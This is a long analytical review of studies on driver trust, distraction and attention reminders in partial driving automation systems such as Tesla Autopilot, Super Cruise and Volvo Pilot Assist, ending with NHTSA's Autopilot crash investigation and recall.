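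*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020), an experiment on instructions, provides better evidence that presentation matters. Participants learned about the same system from a quick-start guide, a video or a person. According to the US Department of Transportation, each format came in two versions, one emphasising the driver's responsibility and the system's limits, the other stressing its capabilities and how much work it would save the driver. Participants answered questions about the system before they drove it. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, which published the study, concluded that subtle differences in information can powerfully influence what people expect.

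### What regular users believed

For *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (2024), Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli surveyed 604 American owners in 2021 to find out what experienced users believe about these systems. All used the assistance regularly, and most had owned their cars for more than a year. About 200 drove Cadillacs with General Motors' Super Cruise, 200 drove Nissans or Infinitis with ProPILOT Assist, and 200 drove Teslas with Autopilot.

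| Share of owners who... | Super Cruise | ProPILOT Assist | Autopilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| were comfortable letting the car drive without watching the road | 53% | 12% | 42% |
| texted at least sometimes, with the system on | 49% | 19% | 44% |
| texted at least sometimes, with the system off | 14% | 10% | 18% |
| thought texting was safe with the system on | 60% | 14% | 32% |
| thought texting was safe with the system off | 2% | 2% | 3% |
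| had received an attention reminder | 90% | 62% | 84% |
| had needed to intervene suddenly when the car did something unexpected | 25% | 23% | 48% |

Hardly anyone in any group thought it safe to text while driving unassisted. More owners thought it safe with the system on, and the increase was largest for Super Cruise, which uses a camera to check where the driver is looking. Although Super Cruise owners were the most likely to have received a reminder, they were also the most likely to believe, mistakenly, that they could stop watching the road.

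Mueller and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the effects of the system from those of the people who choose it, so we cannot conclude that the camera or the reminders caused the belief. Super Cruise allows hands-free driving, which probably makes a car seem more capable, and Cadillac's commercials advertised that feature. Super Cruise owners also differed from the other owners, with about 60% aged 55 or over. In addition, people who look away more will trigger more reminders.

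Owners trusted Nissan's ProPILOT Assist less than Autopilot or Super Cruise. ProPILOT Assist keeps helping when the driver steers within the lane, whereas Autopilot's steering switches off and Super Cruise's pauses. The researchers suggest that sharing the steering reinforces the driver's role. The Nissan system's name also contains the word "assist". Its monitoring is unlikely to explain the lower trust, since it had no lockout and more than a third of owners did not report ever receiving a reminder.

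Most of those who had received reminders were doing something other than driving at the time. Of these drivers, 34% of ProPILOT Assist users and 36% of Autopilot users said the reminders had led them to do this less often, but only 7% of Super Cruise users did. Another 10% of Super Cruise and ProPILOT Assist users and 19% of Autopilot users said they now did it more often. A few had found ways to stop the reminders and carry on, such as strapping a water bottle to the steering wheel.

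Owners generally approved of the safeguards. Only about a fifth of those who had received reminders found them at least somewhat annoying. In each brand, 56% or 57% of all owners called reminders extremely helpful for getting drivers to pay attention, and about half felt extremely safe knowing that the car had them. IIHS's *Consumers want safeguards with partial automation* (2022), a broader survey of more than 1,000 drivers, also found that drivers preferred systems with suitable safeguards.

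Lockouts were less popular with drivers who had experienced them. About 40% of Super Cruise and Autopilot users said that their system had switched off during a drive and refused to restart, although some were describing an ordinary deactivation. Just over half of those who reported a lockout were at least somewhat annoyed by it. Of all Autopilot users surveyed, 43% thought lockouts extremely helpful, compared with 32% of those who reported one. Nine Autopilot users complained that the car had locked them out while their hands were on the wheel.

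Mueller and colleagues see this acceptance as an opportunity to promote safeguards, which is reasonable, because drivers who accept an alert have less reason to defeat it. But the survey also found that safeguards make people feel safer, and a driver who expects the car to warn them if they drift off may feel freer to pick up the phone. The survey did not test for this effect.

### What uneventful miles teach

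When Victor and colleagues asked the drivers who had crashed why they trusted the car so much, many said they had expected it to cope. Others said it had kept its lane and distance well. One said that it "had acted error-free during the drive thus far". After only half an hour, these drivers were treating the car's good performance at following another car as evidence that it would avoid an obstacle.

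A calculation can illustrate how quickly such confidence grows. Suppose a driver has no idea how often the car fails, and treats every failure rate per mile, p, between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Suppose too that each mile is independent of the others. If the rate is p, the chance of n miles without a failure is (1 − p)^n. After seeing n such miles, the driver's belief about p therefore has the density (n + 1)(1 − p)^n, by Bayes' rule. Averaging the chance of another m clean miles over that belief gives

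(n + 1) / (n + m + 1).

With m = 100, the result is about 87% after 653 miles and 99% after 10,000. A driver who commutes 30 miles a day would cover 653 miles in about a month.

Attention reminders don't affect this estimate, because the formula uses only the car's performance, and reminders respond to the driver's behavior. A driver who receives 50 reminders in 653 clean miles and one who receives none both arrive at 87%. A driver could sensibly infer that a carmaker wouldn't add reminders unless it had doubts about the car. But that requires thinking about why the reminders exist, and the interview with the Tesla user suggests that some drivers simply regard them as nagging.

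The illustration understates the problem in one way, because it assumes that a driver with no experience sees only a 1% chance of completing the first 100 miles without a failure. Nobody who believed that would buy the car. Product names, advertising and a salesperson's demonstration give drivers some trust before they start driving, which has the same effect in the formula as failure-free miles already driven. If that first impression were worth 653 miles, a driver would leave the showroom 87% confident of completing the first 100 miles without a failure.

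Driving 10,000 miles without a crash gives a driver good evidence that the car handles ordinary motorway driving, but almost none about whether it is as safe as an attentive human. Victor and colleagues cite a Swedish estimate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries for every 39.1 million kilometres driven in passenger cars. Ten thousand miles is about 16,000 kilometres, less than a two-thousandth of that distance. Those miles may also not include rare hazards, because a car can follow traffic flawlessly for years without meeting a lorry across its path.

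Real systems also make mistakes more often than these drivers seem to notice. The US Department of Transportation's *Evaluation of Active Driving Assistance Systems* summarises 2020 road tests by the motoring organisation AAA, in which something went wrong about once every eight miles. Yet about half of the Autopilot owners in the survey, and three-quarters of the others, did not report ever having to intervene suddenly because of unexpected behaviour. Many had probably corrected small errors without regarding them as failures, or had been looking elsewhere when the car recovered by itself.

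Long use can leave other mistaken beliefs intact. In IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, regular users watched a video of a manoeuvre in which the driver steers. They tended to think their own system would stay on and keep helping, even when it would not.

### Whether training does better

Training might reduce over-trust because it can tell drivers what a reminder leaves out. Parasuraman and Manzey doubted that it could prevent automation bias, but much of the work they reviewed came from aviation and industrial control. Victor and colleagues tested training on drivers in Experiment 3. Their class was far more specific than anything an ordinary buyer receives. It told drivers that the car did not detect objects on the road, and it explained a scenario in which the driver had to brake or steer around an obstacle the system had missed.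 Most participants met exactly that situation on the track between a day and two weeks after the class.

Sixteen of the 60 drivers crashed (27%), compared with 31% of the drivers in Experiment 2 who had read only the two-page manual. Victor and colleagues conclude that trust learned from driving with highly reliable automation may override what drivers learned in class. That would fit the illustration, in which each trouble-free mile adds to the driver's confidence while last week's lesson adds nothing new.

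However, the experiment could not measure how much training helped, because everyone who had to avoid the obstacle had received some instruction. The 30 drivers with the least instruction could not serve as a comparison group because they were in the experiment where the car braked for itself. Training might have halved the number of crashes, and this design would not have revealed it. A substantial majority of the trained drivers, nearly three-quarters, avoided the obstacle. The results show that clear instructions are not enough for everyone, but they do not show that instructions are ineffective.

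FAAC's *Exploring Driver Disengagement During AV/ADAS Operation* describes a similar result. Researchers told drivers about the limits of partial automation immediately before a simulated drive and reminded them that they were responsible for avoiding crashes. When an emergency occurred, 88% had their hands off the wheel, and 53% of the experimental group crashed. Older drivers did much worse, and 44% of those aged 65 or over could not react at all. The drivers probably hadn't forgotten the warning so soon. But the emergency may have been too hard for some of them, and FAAC, a company that makes driving simulators, only summarizes the research.

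Training can help drivers read an assistance system's display, but they also need to predict when the system will stop helping. IIHS showed 80 volunteers videos from behind the wheel of a 2017 Mercedes-Benz E-Class and asked whether its assistance features were active. Half had first received a brief introduction to the dashboard icons. IIHS reports that most of the untrained volunteers struggled to recognise when lane centring was inactive, while many of the trained ones got it right. Even the trained volunteers often couldn't explain why it had stopped. Most people in both groups were confused when the car had not detected a vehicle ahead because that vehicle was still out of range.

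Singer and Jenness showed that information can change drivers' expectations before a drive, and the Volvo experiments suggest that half an hour of smooth driving can undo at least some of that change. Both results could hold if training sets drivers' initial expectations and experience then changes them. If so, the timing of instruction would matter, because the effect of a single lesson at the dealership could weaken over thousands of uneventful miles. None of these experiments tested repeated training, or training given in the car shortly after a driver had relied too much on the system.

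*Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of evidence for the British government, found that many drivers were unsure of their own responsibilities and overestimated what the systems could do. It also linked inappropriate levels of trust to reduced attention and slower responses.

### When the car makes a mistake

A failure that the driver notices is direct evidence about the car, so it should lower trust even when a reminder does not. In the laboratory experiments that Lee and See reviewed, trust fell when a fault occurred and then recovered. Trust was also lower after a failure in the Volvo experiments. Drivers rated their trust in the car at about 6 out of 7 in Experiment 1, where it stopped for the obstacle, and at an average of 4.5 in Experiments 2 and 3, where it failed to react. Those in Experiments 2 and 3 had also received reminders and more instruction,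 so the failure may account for only part of the difference.

The effect may be brief, or limited to one kind of failure. Halfway through Experiment 2, the car slowly drifted into the next lane. Six of the 16 drivers did nothing to correct it, and the car eventually steered back by itself. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag. The group's average trust was 4.3, barely lower than in Experiment 3, where the car had not drifted. Victor and colleagues suggest that drivers may have regained their trust within 15 minutes, or that the drift may not have taught them anything about how the car handles obstacles. A third possible explanation is that some drivers trusted the car more because it corrected its own mistake.

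The same illustrative driver loses less confidence from a failure after driving more miles. If one of the n miles so far contained a failure, the chance that the next m miles will be clean is n(n + 1) / ((n + m)(n + m + 1)). A single failure in the first 653 miles lowers the driver's confidence that the next 100 miles will be clean from 87% to 75%, and roughly 700 more clean miles restore it. A single failure in the first 10,000 miles lowers it only from 99% to 98%. An experienced owner would need a very alarming failure, or several, to become as cautious as a new owner.

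The brands whose owners had seen more failures did not have more cautious owners either. Autopilot users were about twice as likely as the others to have had to intervene suddenly, yet they were far more comfortable than ProPILOT Assist users with letting the car drive unwatched. Owners who look away more may also run into more surprises, so the comparison cannot show how a failure affects an individual driver's trust. The Mountain View driver's history is more direct evidence, because he still played a game on his phone after having to correct steering errors.

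## 2021 to 2025: month-long studies of drivers on public roads

The drives on Volvo's test track lasted about half an hour, too short to show how people adapt to alerts they receive every day. To study that, researchers from IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) filmed volunteers who borrowed a car with partial automation for a month and used it as their own. One study followed 14 people in Tesla Model 3s, and the other followed 29 people in Volvo S90s. Both appeared in September 2024 and then in journals in 2025, but the Volvo recordings date from 2016 to 2019, and the Teslas ran software from 2021 and 2022.

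### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 drivers who had never used partial automation. Twelve were men, and the group's average age was 39. Each received 30 minutes of training in the parked car and an hour on the road trying out the assistance. Over the following month they drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 attention reminders. Analysts watched the video from ten seconds before each alert sequence to ten seconds after it, and recorded where the driver looked, how many hands touched the wheel and what else the driver was doing.

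The car used the four-phase sequence that starts with a silent icon and ends with a slowdown and a lockout. The silent phase could last about 15 seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel 400 metres. In 98% of cases, the alert ended in the silent phase. The other 72 alerts escalated, and 16 of those ended in a lockout.

Drivers stopped about two-thirds of the alerts by nudging the steering wheel, and 126 times they did so with a knee or another part of the body instead of a hand. They stopped another 14% by turning a small scroll wheel on the steering wheel, which the car also accepted as a sign of engagement.

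| Week | First-stage alerts | Escalated alerts | First-stage alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 38 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 866 | 17 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 8 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 1,104 | 9 | 331 | 1.5 |
| Change from week 1 to week 4 | up 39% | down 76% | up 26% | down 64% |

The raw counts depend on how far people drove, while the rates come from a statistical model that adjusts for mileage and differences between drivers. The number of first-stage alerts rose by 39%, but the rate per mile rose by 26%, which suggests that the group drove about 10% more miles on Autopilot in week 4 than in week 1. The number of escalated alerts fell by 76%, but the rate per mile fell by 64%, perhaps because the drivers who triggered most of them were using Autopilot less by the end.

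The increase in first-stage alerts is fairly well established, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 38%. The size of the fall in escalations is less certain, ranging from 23% to 83%, because few escalations occurred.

Reminders became more frequent, but a smaller share of them escalated. Drivers went from one reminder every 3.8 miles to one every 3.0, which is one every three minutes at 60 mph. By the modelled rates, about 1.6% of reminders escalated in week 1 and about 0.5% in week 4. (The raw counts give 4.6% and 0.8%, because a few drivers with many escalations weigh more heavily in them.) A carmaker would therefore conclude that its safeguard was working if it tracked escalations, but not if it tracked all reminders.

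Drivers also ended first-stage alerts slightly faster, after an estimated 3.1 seconds in week 4 compared with 3.5 in week 1. But they received more of these alerts per mile, so the silent icon was displayed for longer overall. Multiplying the alert rates by the durations gives about 15 minutes per 1,000 miles in week 1 and 17 in week 4.

### What the drivers learned

Mueller and colleagues had a hypothesis that fits this pattern. Regular users dislike lockouts much more than reminders, so they may learn how long they can ignore the road before the unpleasant stages begin. They would then disengage more often but for shorter periods, triggering more first-stage alerts and fewer escalated ones.

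Earlier track research had suggested that drivers learn when to expect the next reminder, but the Tesla drivers seem to have learned to wait for the silent icon and then respond. First-stage alerts became more common, whereas they would have become rarer if drivers had anticipated the icon and nudged the wheel just before it appeared. Some drivers may also have anticipated it, but a nudge that prevented an alert would not appear in the data because analysts looked only at the periods around alerts.

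Drivers' hand movements support this interpretation. When their hands were off the wheel at the start of an alert, drivers took about 2.8 seconds to put one back in both week 1 and week 4. But after the alert ended, they let go again about 1.1 seconds sooner in week 4 than in week 1. In the periods around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points over the month.

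Pnina Gershon of MIT, who worked on both month-long studies, calls such responses "check behaviors", as quoted in the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics' *NTSB Investigation into Fatal BlueCruise Crashes Highlights Opportunity for Human-Aware Technology* (2026). For example, a driver briefly touches the wheel to satisfy the monitor, then goes back to driving hands-free. The Tesla drivers became quicker at this minimal compliance with practice.

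The changes in where drivers looked were smaller. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time they spent looking down or over their shoulder rose by 9 percentage points between weeks 1 and 4, while the share spent looking at the car's central display fell by 8 points. Most of the increase therefore replaced time looking at the display, and time looking at the road barely changed. The shift might still be worse for safety, because the display shows the car's speed and the state of Autopilot, while a phone in the driver's lap shows neither. But the display also shows music and messages, and the analysts could not tell which of these a driver was looking at.

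The reminder drew drivers' eyes away from the road. In the ten seconds before a first-stage alert, drivers looked at the road 77% of the time. This fell to 56% during the alert, for about three seconds, and recovered to 74% afterwards. Glances at the display rose from 12% to 32% during the alert. The Model 3 has no instrument panel behind the steering wheel, so drivers have to look at the central screen to read the message.

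Most drivers also did not stop their other activities after an alert. Drivers spent 26% of the time before a first-stage alert on activities unrelated to driving, such as using a phone, eating or talking to a passenger, and 23% of the time after it. For alerts that had escalated to loud tones, the figures were 49% before and 47% after, a difference well within the margin of error. Over the month, the share of time spent on these activities around first-stage alerts rose by 9 percentage points.

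### Alerts with a hand already on the wheel

In 52% of first-stage hands-on-wheel alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand touching the wheel when the alert began, but apparently wasn't turning it enough for the system to detect the hand.

The car alerted these drivers even though they were following Tesla's instruction to keep their hands on the wheel. They could learn from such alerts that they had to move the wheel, which has little to do with supervising the car. But the alerts were not necessarily false alarms about attention, because a driver with a hand on the wheel may still be distracted.

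The problem was at least as common in the more serious alerts. Among escalated alerts with usable video, 67% began with a hand on the wheel. Analysts could see the driver's hands in nine of the 16 lockouts, and eight of those nine began with a hand on the wheel. Nine Autopilot owners had complained of this in the earlier survey, and the video suggests that at least some of them were right. However, drivers in escalated sequences were also much more likely to be doing something else. In many of these lockouts, the driver may plausibly have rested one hand on the wheel, been busy with the other and not noticed the silent icon.

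First-stage alerts rose by 26% overall, but this does not measure how much more often drivers let go of the wheel, because some alerts came while they were holding it. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of alerts in week 1 but only 43% in week 4. Applied to the modelled rates, those shares imply that first-stage alerts with a hand on the wheel fell from roughly 210 to 140 per 1,000 miles, while those with both hands off rose from about 50 to 190. These figures are rough because they assume that alerts with unusable video were like the rest. They suggest that drivers learned to move the wheel enough for the system to register their hands, but also that they let go for long enough to trigger an alert far more often than the 26% increase indicates.

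### Whether lockouts deter

Mueller and colleagues expected few lockouts, if any, in a month of ordinary driving. They recorded 16, but one driver had 12 of them. Three others had the remaining four, and ten drivers had none.

Lockouts fell from nine in week 1 to four in week 2, two in week 3 and one in week 4. The driver with 12 lockouts also became quicker to respond once an alert sequence had reached its final stages. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the slowdown and lockout effectively deter excessive misuse, both immediately and over the longer term, especially among people prone to repeated long lapses.

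A lockout forces the driver to steer, and some drivers would not have stopped using Autopilot without one. After five of the 16 lockouts, the driver tried to switch Autopilot back on, in two cases within two seconds. Mueller and colleagues note that these drivers may not have seen or understood the message that it was unavailable for the rest of the drive. Either way, if the car had only slowed down, they could have resumed using Autopilot almost at once.

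The evidence for a longer-term effect is weak. Lockouts became rarer, but so did escalated alerts that stopped short of a lockout, which fell from 29 in week 1 to eight in week 4. About a quarter of escalated alerts ended in a lockout in each of the first three weeks, and one in nine did in week 4. Fear of a lockout may have made drivers respond before an alert escalated, but the figures would look much the same if drivers were just learning how the alerts worked.

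A better test would compare a driver's next few trips after a lockout with the same driver's trips after an escalation that stopped short of one. Sixteen lockouts, most from one driver, are too few for that. That driver's record could also be evidence against deterrence, since the first several lockouts did not prevent the later ones. The driver may have needed many lockouts before changing, or may have changed for some other reason. The study also cannot show whether the threat of a lockout affected the ten drivers who never had one.

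### Whether the drivers became safer

Mueller and colleagues interpret their results fairly hopefully. They write that the findings "illustrate that it is possible to shape safer driving behavior with robust safeguards", a conclusion they kept almost word for word in the journal version of May 2025. They reason that drivers who can learn the rules of a lenient system can also learn those of a stricter one. They therefore suggest that systems remind drivers earlier, escalate faster, and take account of how often a driver has triggered alerts during the trip. They say this needs further testing.

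David Harkey, the president of IIHS, was more pessimistic in the IIHS release *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). He said that if a car trains people to think paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds, "that's exactly what they'll do". Alexandra Mueller, the study's lead author, took a similar position in the same release. She called escalating reminders "very effective in getting drivers to change their behavior", but said that better safeguards were needed to turn this change into more attentive driving.

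Both agree that drivers learned what the car required. Whether this made them safer depends partly on how dangerous long lapses are compared with short ones. From week 1 to week 4, first-stage alerts rose by 69 per 1,000 miles and escalated alerts fell by 2.7, or about 26 additional first-stage alerts for each escalation avoided. If each alert marked a lapse, an escalated lapse would have to be more than 26 times as dangerous as a short one for this change to reduce risk.

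That is possible, because the average escalated sequence lasted 18 seconds, compared with three seconds for a first-stage alert, and looking away becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. However, IIHS also points out that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. The alert data cannot settle this, because many alerts did not mark a lapse and some lapses probably triggered no alert.

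The word "safer" therefore goes beyond what the study measured. The study recorded no crash outcomes and had no comparison group driving without reminders, so it cannot show whether the reminders slowed distraction a great deal or not at all. Analysts examined only the time around alerts, so they could not say whether drivers became more distracted over whole trips. Gaze data were also missing for about a third of first-stage alerts and 58% of escalated ones, often because the driver wore sunglasses or it was dark. Lapses are likely to be most dangerous in the dark, so the missing cases may differ from the rest.

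The recommended faster escalation would also have penalised drivers sooner for holding the wheel without moving it, because the steering sensor in these cars could not detect still hands. A stricter system needs a sensor that can detect when a driver is complying.

### A month with Volvo's Pilot Assist

*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) avoided two of these weaknesses. The researchers coded drivers' behaviour throughout their motorway driving, not only around alerts, and compared the same people with the assistance on and off. The 29 volunteers, from the Boston area, drove 2017 Volvo S90s with Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that requires hands on the wheel and checks with a torque sensor. The main measure was the share of time drivers spent on activities that occupy the eyes and hands, such as using a phone or touchscreen, eating and grooming.

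Volvo dealers updated the cars' software twice during the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automated steering available on stretches where it had previously cut out. Group C drove after the second, which gave the hands-on-wheel reminder a clearer icon that turned from amber to red, and tones that repeated and then pulsed.

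| Group | Unassisted, weeks 1–2 | Unassisted, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, first and second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.6 and 1.0 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 2.4 and 0.6 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 18.0 and 7.9 |

At first, drivers in Groups A and B were less distracted with Pilot Assist on than when driving unassisted. By the second half of the month, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled and exceeded their distraction when driving unassisted. Drivers in Group C were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist on from the beginning.

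IIHS says that all three groups engaged in distracting activities more often with Pilot Assist than without it, but for groups A and B this is true only of the second half of the month. Averages for the whole month, weighted by hours, show that group A spent about 11% of its Pilot Assist time on such activities and 14% of its unassisted time. For group B, the figures were about 11% and 12%. Only group C was clearly more distracted with the system on, at 32% compared with 17%.

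The second-half figures for groups A and B are also based on very little driving. Group B's ten drivers used Pilot Assist for a combined 36 minutes in those two weeks, so the 24.7% represents about nine minutes of activity, nearly all of it eating, grooming or similar tasks. One or two meals could account for much of that time. In group A, the odds of distraction with Pilot Assist roughly tripled, but the confidence interval (0.96 to 11.2) just includes 1, which would mean no change.

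Some of the increase in distraction may come from a change in which drivers were using the system. Both groups used Pilot Assist less in the second half, and Reagan and colleagues think some people tried it cautiously and then decided against it. If those cautious drivers stopped using it, the remaining Pilot Assist time would come from more relaxed drivers, and average distraction would rise even if no individual driver became more distracted.

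An earlier paper on Group A shows how sensitive such small datasets can be. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) originally reported that the likelihood of disengagement had more than doubled by the end of a month with Pilot Assist. The researchers then found errors in how analysts had coded the video, and in the corrected data the likelihood had more than tripled. The correction notice adds that drivers had become 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel since the start of the study. In the 2024 analysis, the 17-fold difference is between Pilot Assist and unassisted driving in the second half, and the odds of hands-off driving with Pilot Assist had risen about tenfold since the start. The increase is large either way, from 0.5% to 6.2% of the time.

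### Stronger reminders and more distraction

Group C received the strongest reminders and was the most distracted, but this does not show that the reminders backfired, because the group also differed in other ways. The researchers had changed their recruitment to find people who drove at least 100 miles a week on motorways, and group C drove more than twice as many hours as either of the other groups. In training, groups A and B heard scripts that emphasised the system's limits, while group C heard about its benefits and watched a researcher demonstrate it. Singer and Jenness had found that such differences in presentation can change what people expect of a system.

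The redesigned reminder may have gotten drivers to put their hands back on the wheel sooner. In the second half of the month, the average hands-off episode with Pilot Assist lasted 11.1 seconds in group A and 3.8 seconds in group C. Volvo representatives thought the shorter episodes matched the aims of both the new reminder and other changes that let drivers steer more without switching off the assistance. Group C drivers had both hands off the wheel for only about 2% of their Pilot Assist time but spent a third of it on other activities, almost all of which a torque sensor would have missed.

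That third includes some activities whose crash risk is unclear, as Reagan and colleagues acknowledge. Holding a phone made up the largest part of group C's distraction, but drivers spent less than 1% of their Pilot Assist time manipulating one, for example by typing.

The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that group C's extensive motorway driving may explain its high distraction from the start. These drivers spent more time on the roads where Pilot Assist works best, so they would have seen it perform well sooner. This fits the earlier illustration of how trouble-free miles build confidence, but the study cannot separate the effect of motorway driving from the effects of the training or the updates.

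Reagan and colleagues conclude that cars need monitoring that ensures drivers attend to the road, and they suggest combining steering that works with the driver with reminders based on monitoring both the driver's eyes and hands. They leave open whether partial automation makes driving more dangerous overall. They say that depends on whether the car's help when a driver is distracted outweighs the extra distraction it encourages, and nobody had yet shown which effect is larger.

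### Longer studies

Drivers in both month-long studies were getting used to an unfamiliar car as well as its automation. People might eat or use the touchscreen more after a few weeks in any new car. The Volvo results give some support to this explanation, because distraction during unassisted driving also rose significantly in groups A and C.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023), in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, designed a study that could separate the two effects. They lent a Tesla, Volvo, Nissan or Cadillac to 30 commuters in Utah who had never used partial automation, and filmed them while they commuted for six to eight weeks. On one day each week, the drivers were told not to use the automation, whatever the traffic, so each person drove the same route in the same car with and without it. On other days, they could switch it off when traffic became difficult.

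As in the Tesla study, warnings from the car became more frequent as drivers gained experience, but the results for distraction were different. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues (2023) report on the same project for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety in *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*. They found that drivers did more unrelated activities as the weeks passed, but that the increase did not differ clearly between days with and without automation. They suggest that drivers may have become more comfortable multitasking in those particular cars rather than relying too much on the automation. Cooper and colleagues also found no significant rise in fatigue or fidgeting with the automation on.

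This is the strongest evidence against blaming automation for all the distraction in the IIHS and MIT studies, but it is not conclusive. A study of 30 people can easily miss a moderate difference, and habits drivers form with the assistance on may carry over to the day they drive without it. The rise in warnings is harder to explain by comfort with the car alone, because many warnings come from the system's checks on the driver's hands or eyes. Strayer and colleagues interpret the rise as drivers becoming more relaxed about supervising the automation.

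The Utah researchers also surveyed drivers about their attitudes, which the IIHS and MIT analyses did not track. Over the six to eight weeks, drivers became more willing to give up control and more comfortable using the automation without watching it closely. Their confidence grew even though they received more and more warnings. Some of this confidence may have been justified by how well the cars drove. Drivers also said they were less likely to use the automation in risky conditions, and the video showed them using it less when driving was demanding.

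Tests of attention gave mixed results. Strayer and colleagues measured drivers' responses to a simple signal on two stretches of motorway, before and after six weeks of practice on their commutes. Drivers seemed to work harder with the automation on than when driving manually, possibly because they were watching it carefully. After the practice, they devoted less attention to driving with the automation on, at least on the easier stretch.

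Few studies have followed the same drivers for longer than a month. Mueller and colleagues could not tell whether behaviour had settled by week 4, and wrote in 2024 that MIT researchers were already following Tesla owners in their own cars for longer. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, studied repeated drives in a simulator instead. Across two studies, 45 people each made five 25-minute city drives over about two weeks. The simulated car allowed hands-free driving but tracked drivers' eyes, and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds, or for a total of ten seconds within any 30.

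In the first study, the automation handled the city without difficulty. In the second, it sometimes reached a limit and, four seconds before switching off, asked the driver to take over. Nkusi and colleagues found that these requests kept drivers' trust closer to what the system could do, sustained their monitoring and improved how they intervened. Drivers learn from such a request that the car cannot handle the situation ahead, which they would not learn from a reminder to look up. But when the automation failed without warning, the researchers still found what they call "alarming driver behavior", despite driver monitoring that followed the current UN rules. Drivers faced no physical danger in the simulator, and different people took part in each study, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial.

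## 2021 to 2026: the Tesla Autopilot recall and the inquiry into whether it worked

On 13 August 2021, NHTSA opened an investigation into 11 incidents involving stationary emergency vehicles and Teslas with Autosteer on. It expanded the inquiry in June 2022 under the file number EA22002. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars to strengthen Autopilot's safeguards. NHTSA examined what drivers had done and how the safeguards had worked before known crashes, whereas the month-long study of Tesla drivers had recorded thousands of reminders but could not connect them to crashes.

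### The crash review

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes, up to August 2023, that initial reports had linked to Autopilot. Investigators examined 446 of them closely, using onboard video, data logs and crash recorders. For the other 510 they relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts, with video and logs in some cases.

| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
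|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Car lost grip on a wet or slippery road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver cancelled the steering, apparently by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 131 | 4 |
| Set aside: Autopilot not fully on, or unrelated | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: Full Self-Driving Beta in use | 75 | 1 |
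| Set aside: other | 37 | 0 |

NHTSA based its findings on the 467 crashes in the first three rows. The frontal crashes were the deadliest, and killed 14 people.

Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes to work out how long an engaged driver could have seen the hazard before impact. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them (54%), including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. Only eight drivers had less than two seconds. Investigators also established how drivers responded in 135 incidents. The driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all in 82% of these, and steered that late or not at all in 78%.

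A fatal crash at Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023 closely resembled those at Williston and Delray Beach. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of an articulated lorry turning across a rural highway. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

These percentages do not show how often Autopilot drivers are inattentive. Drivers who brake in time are missing from crash data, so late responses will be common in any set of frontal crashes, with or without automation. NHTSA gave no comparable figures for manually driven cars.

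The stronger finding is that these drivers crashed "despite fulfilling Tesla's pre-recall driver engagement monitoring criteria", as NHTSA wrote. This needs no comparison group, because if a driver meets the monitor's criteria and then fails to react to a lorry that has been in view for five seconds, the monitor has failed in that case. The Mountain View crash had already shown that this could happen to one driver, and NHTSA found the same pattern across every version of Tesla's hardware.

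NHTSA treats a late response as a sign that the driver was not engaged. In some of these crashes, the driver may instead have been watching the road but expecting the car to respond, as in Volvo's track experiments. Better monitoring would not have prevented such crashes.

The accidental cancellations involve a different mistake, which engineers call mode confusion, in which the driver is wrong about what the car is doing at that moment rather than what it can do. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, Autosteer switched off but the cruise control stayed on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. Of the 55 such crashes that investigators studied in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after Autosteer switched off. Drivers had to turn the wheel slightly to satisfy the hands-on-wheel check, so some may have turned it too far.

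### How Autopilot differed from its rivals

NHTSA also collected information from other carmakers and tested their systems. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" because Autopilot did much of the driving and could be used in many places, but had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged.

Autopilot resisted when a driver tried to adjust the car's path by hand, and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. In the other systems that NHTSA tested, lane centring paused while the driver steered and then resumed automatically. NHTSA thought that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. ProPILOT Assist owners were more cautious in the survey of regular users, which is consistent with this.

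NHTSA also argued that the name "Autopilot" suggests the driver is not in control and may lead people to trust the automation too much, an effect Teoh's telephone survey had already measured. Tesla's rivals tended to use words such as "assist", "sense" or "team" instead.

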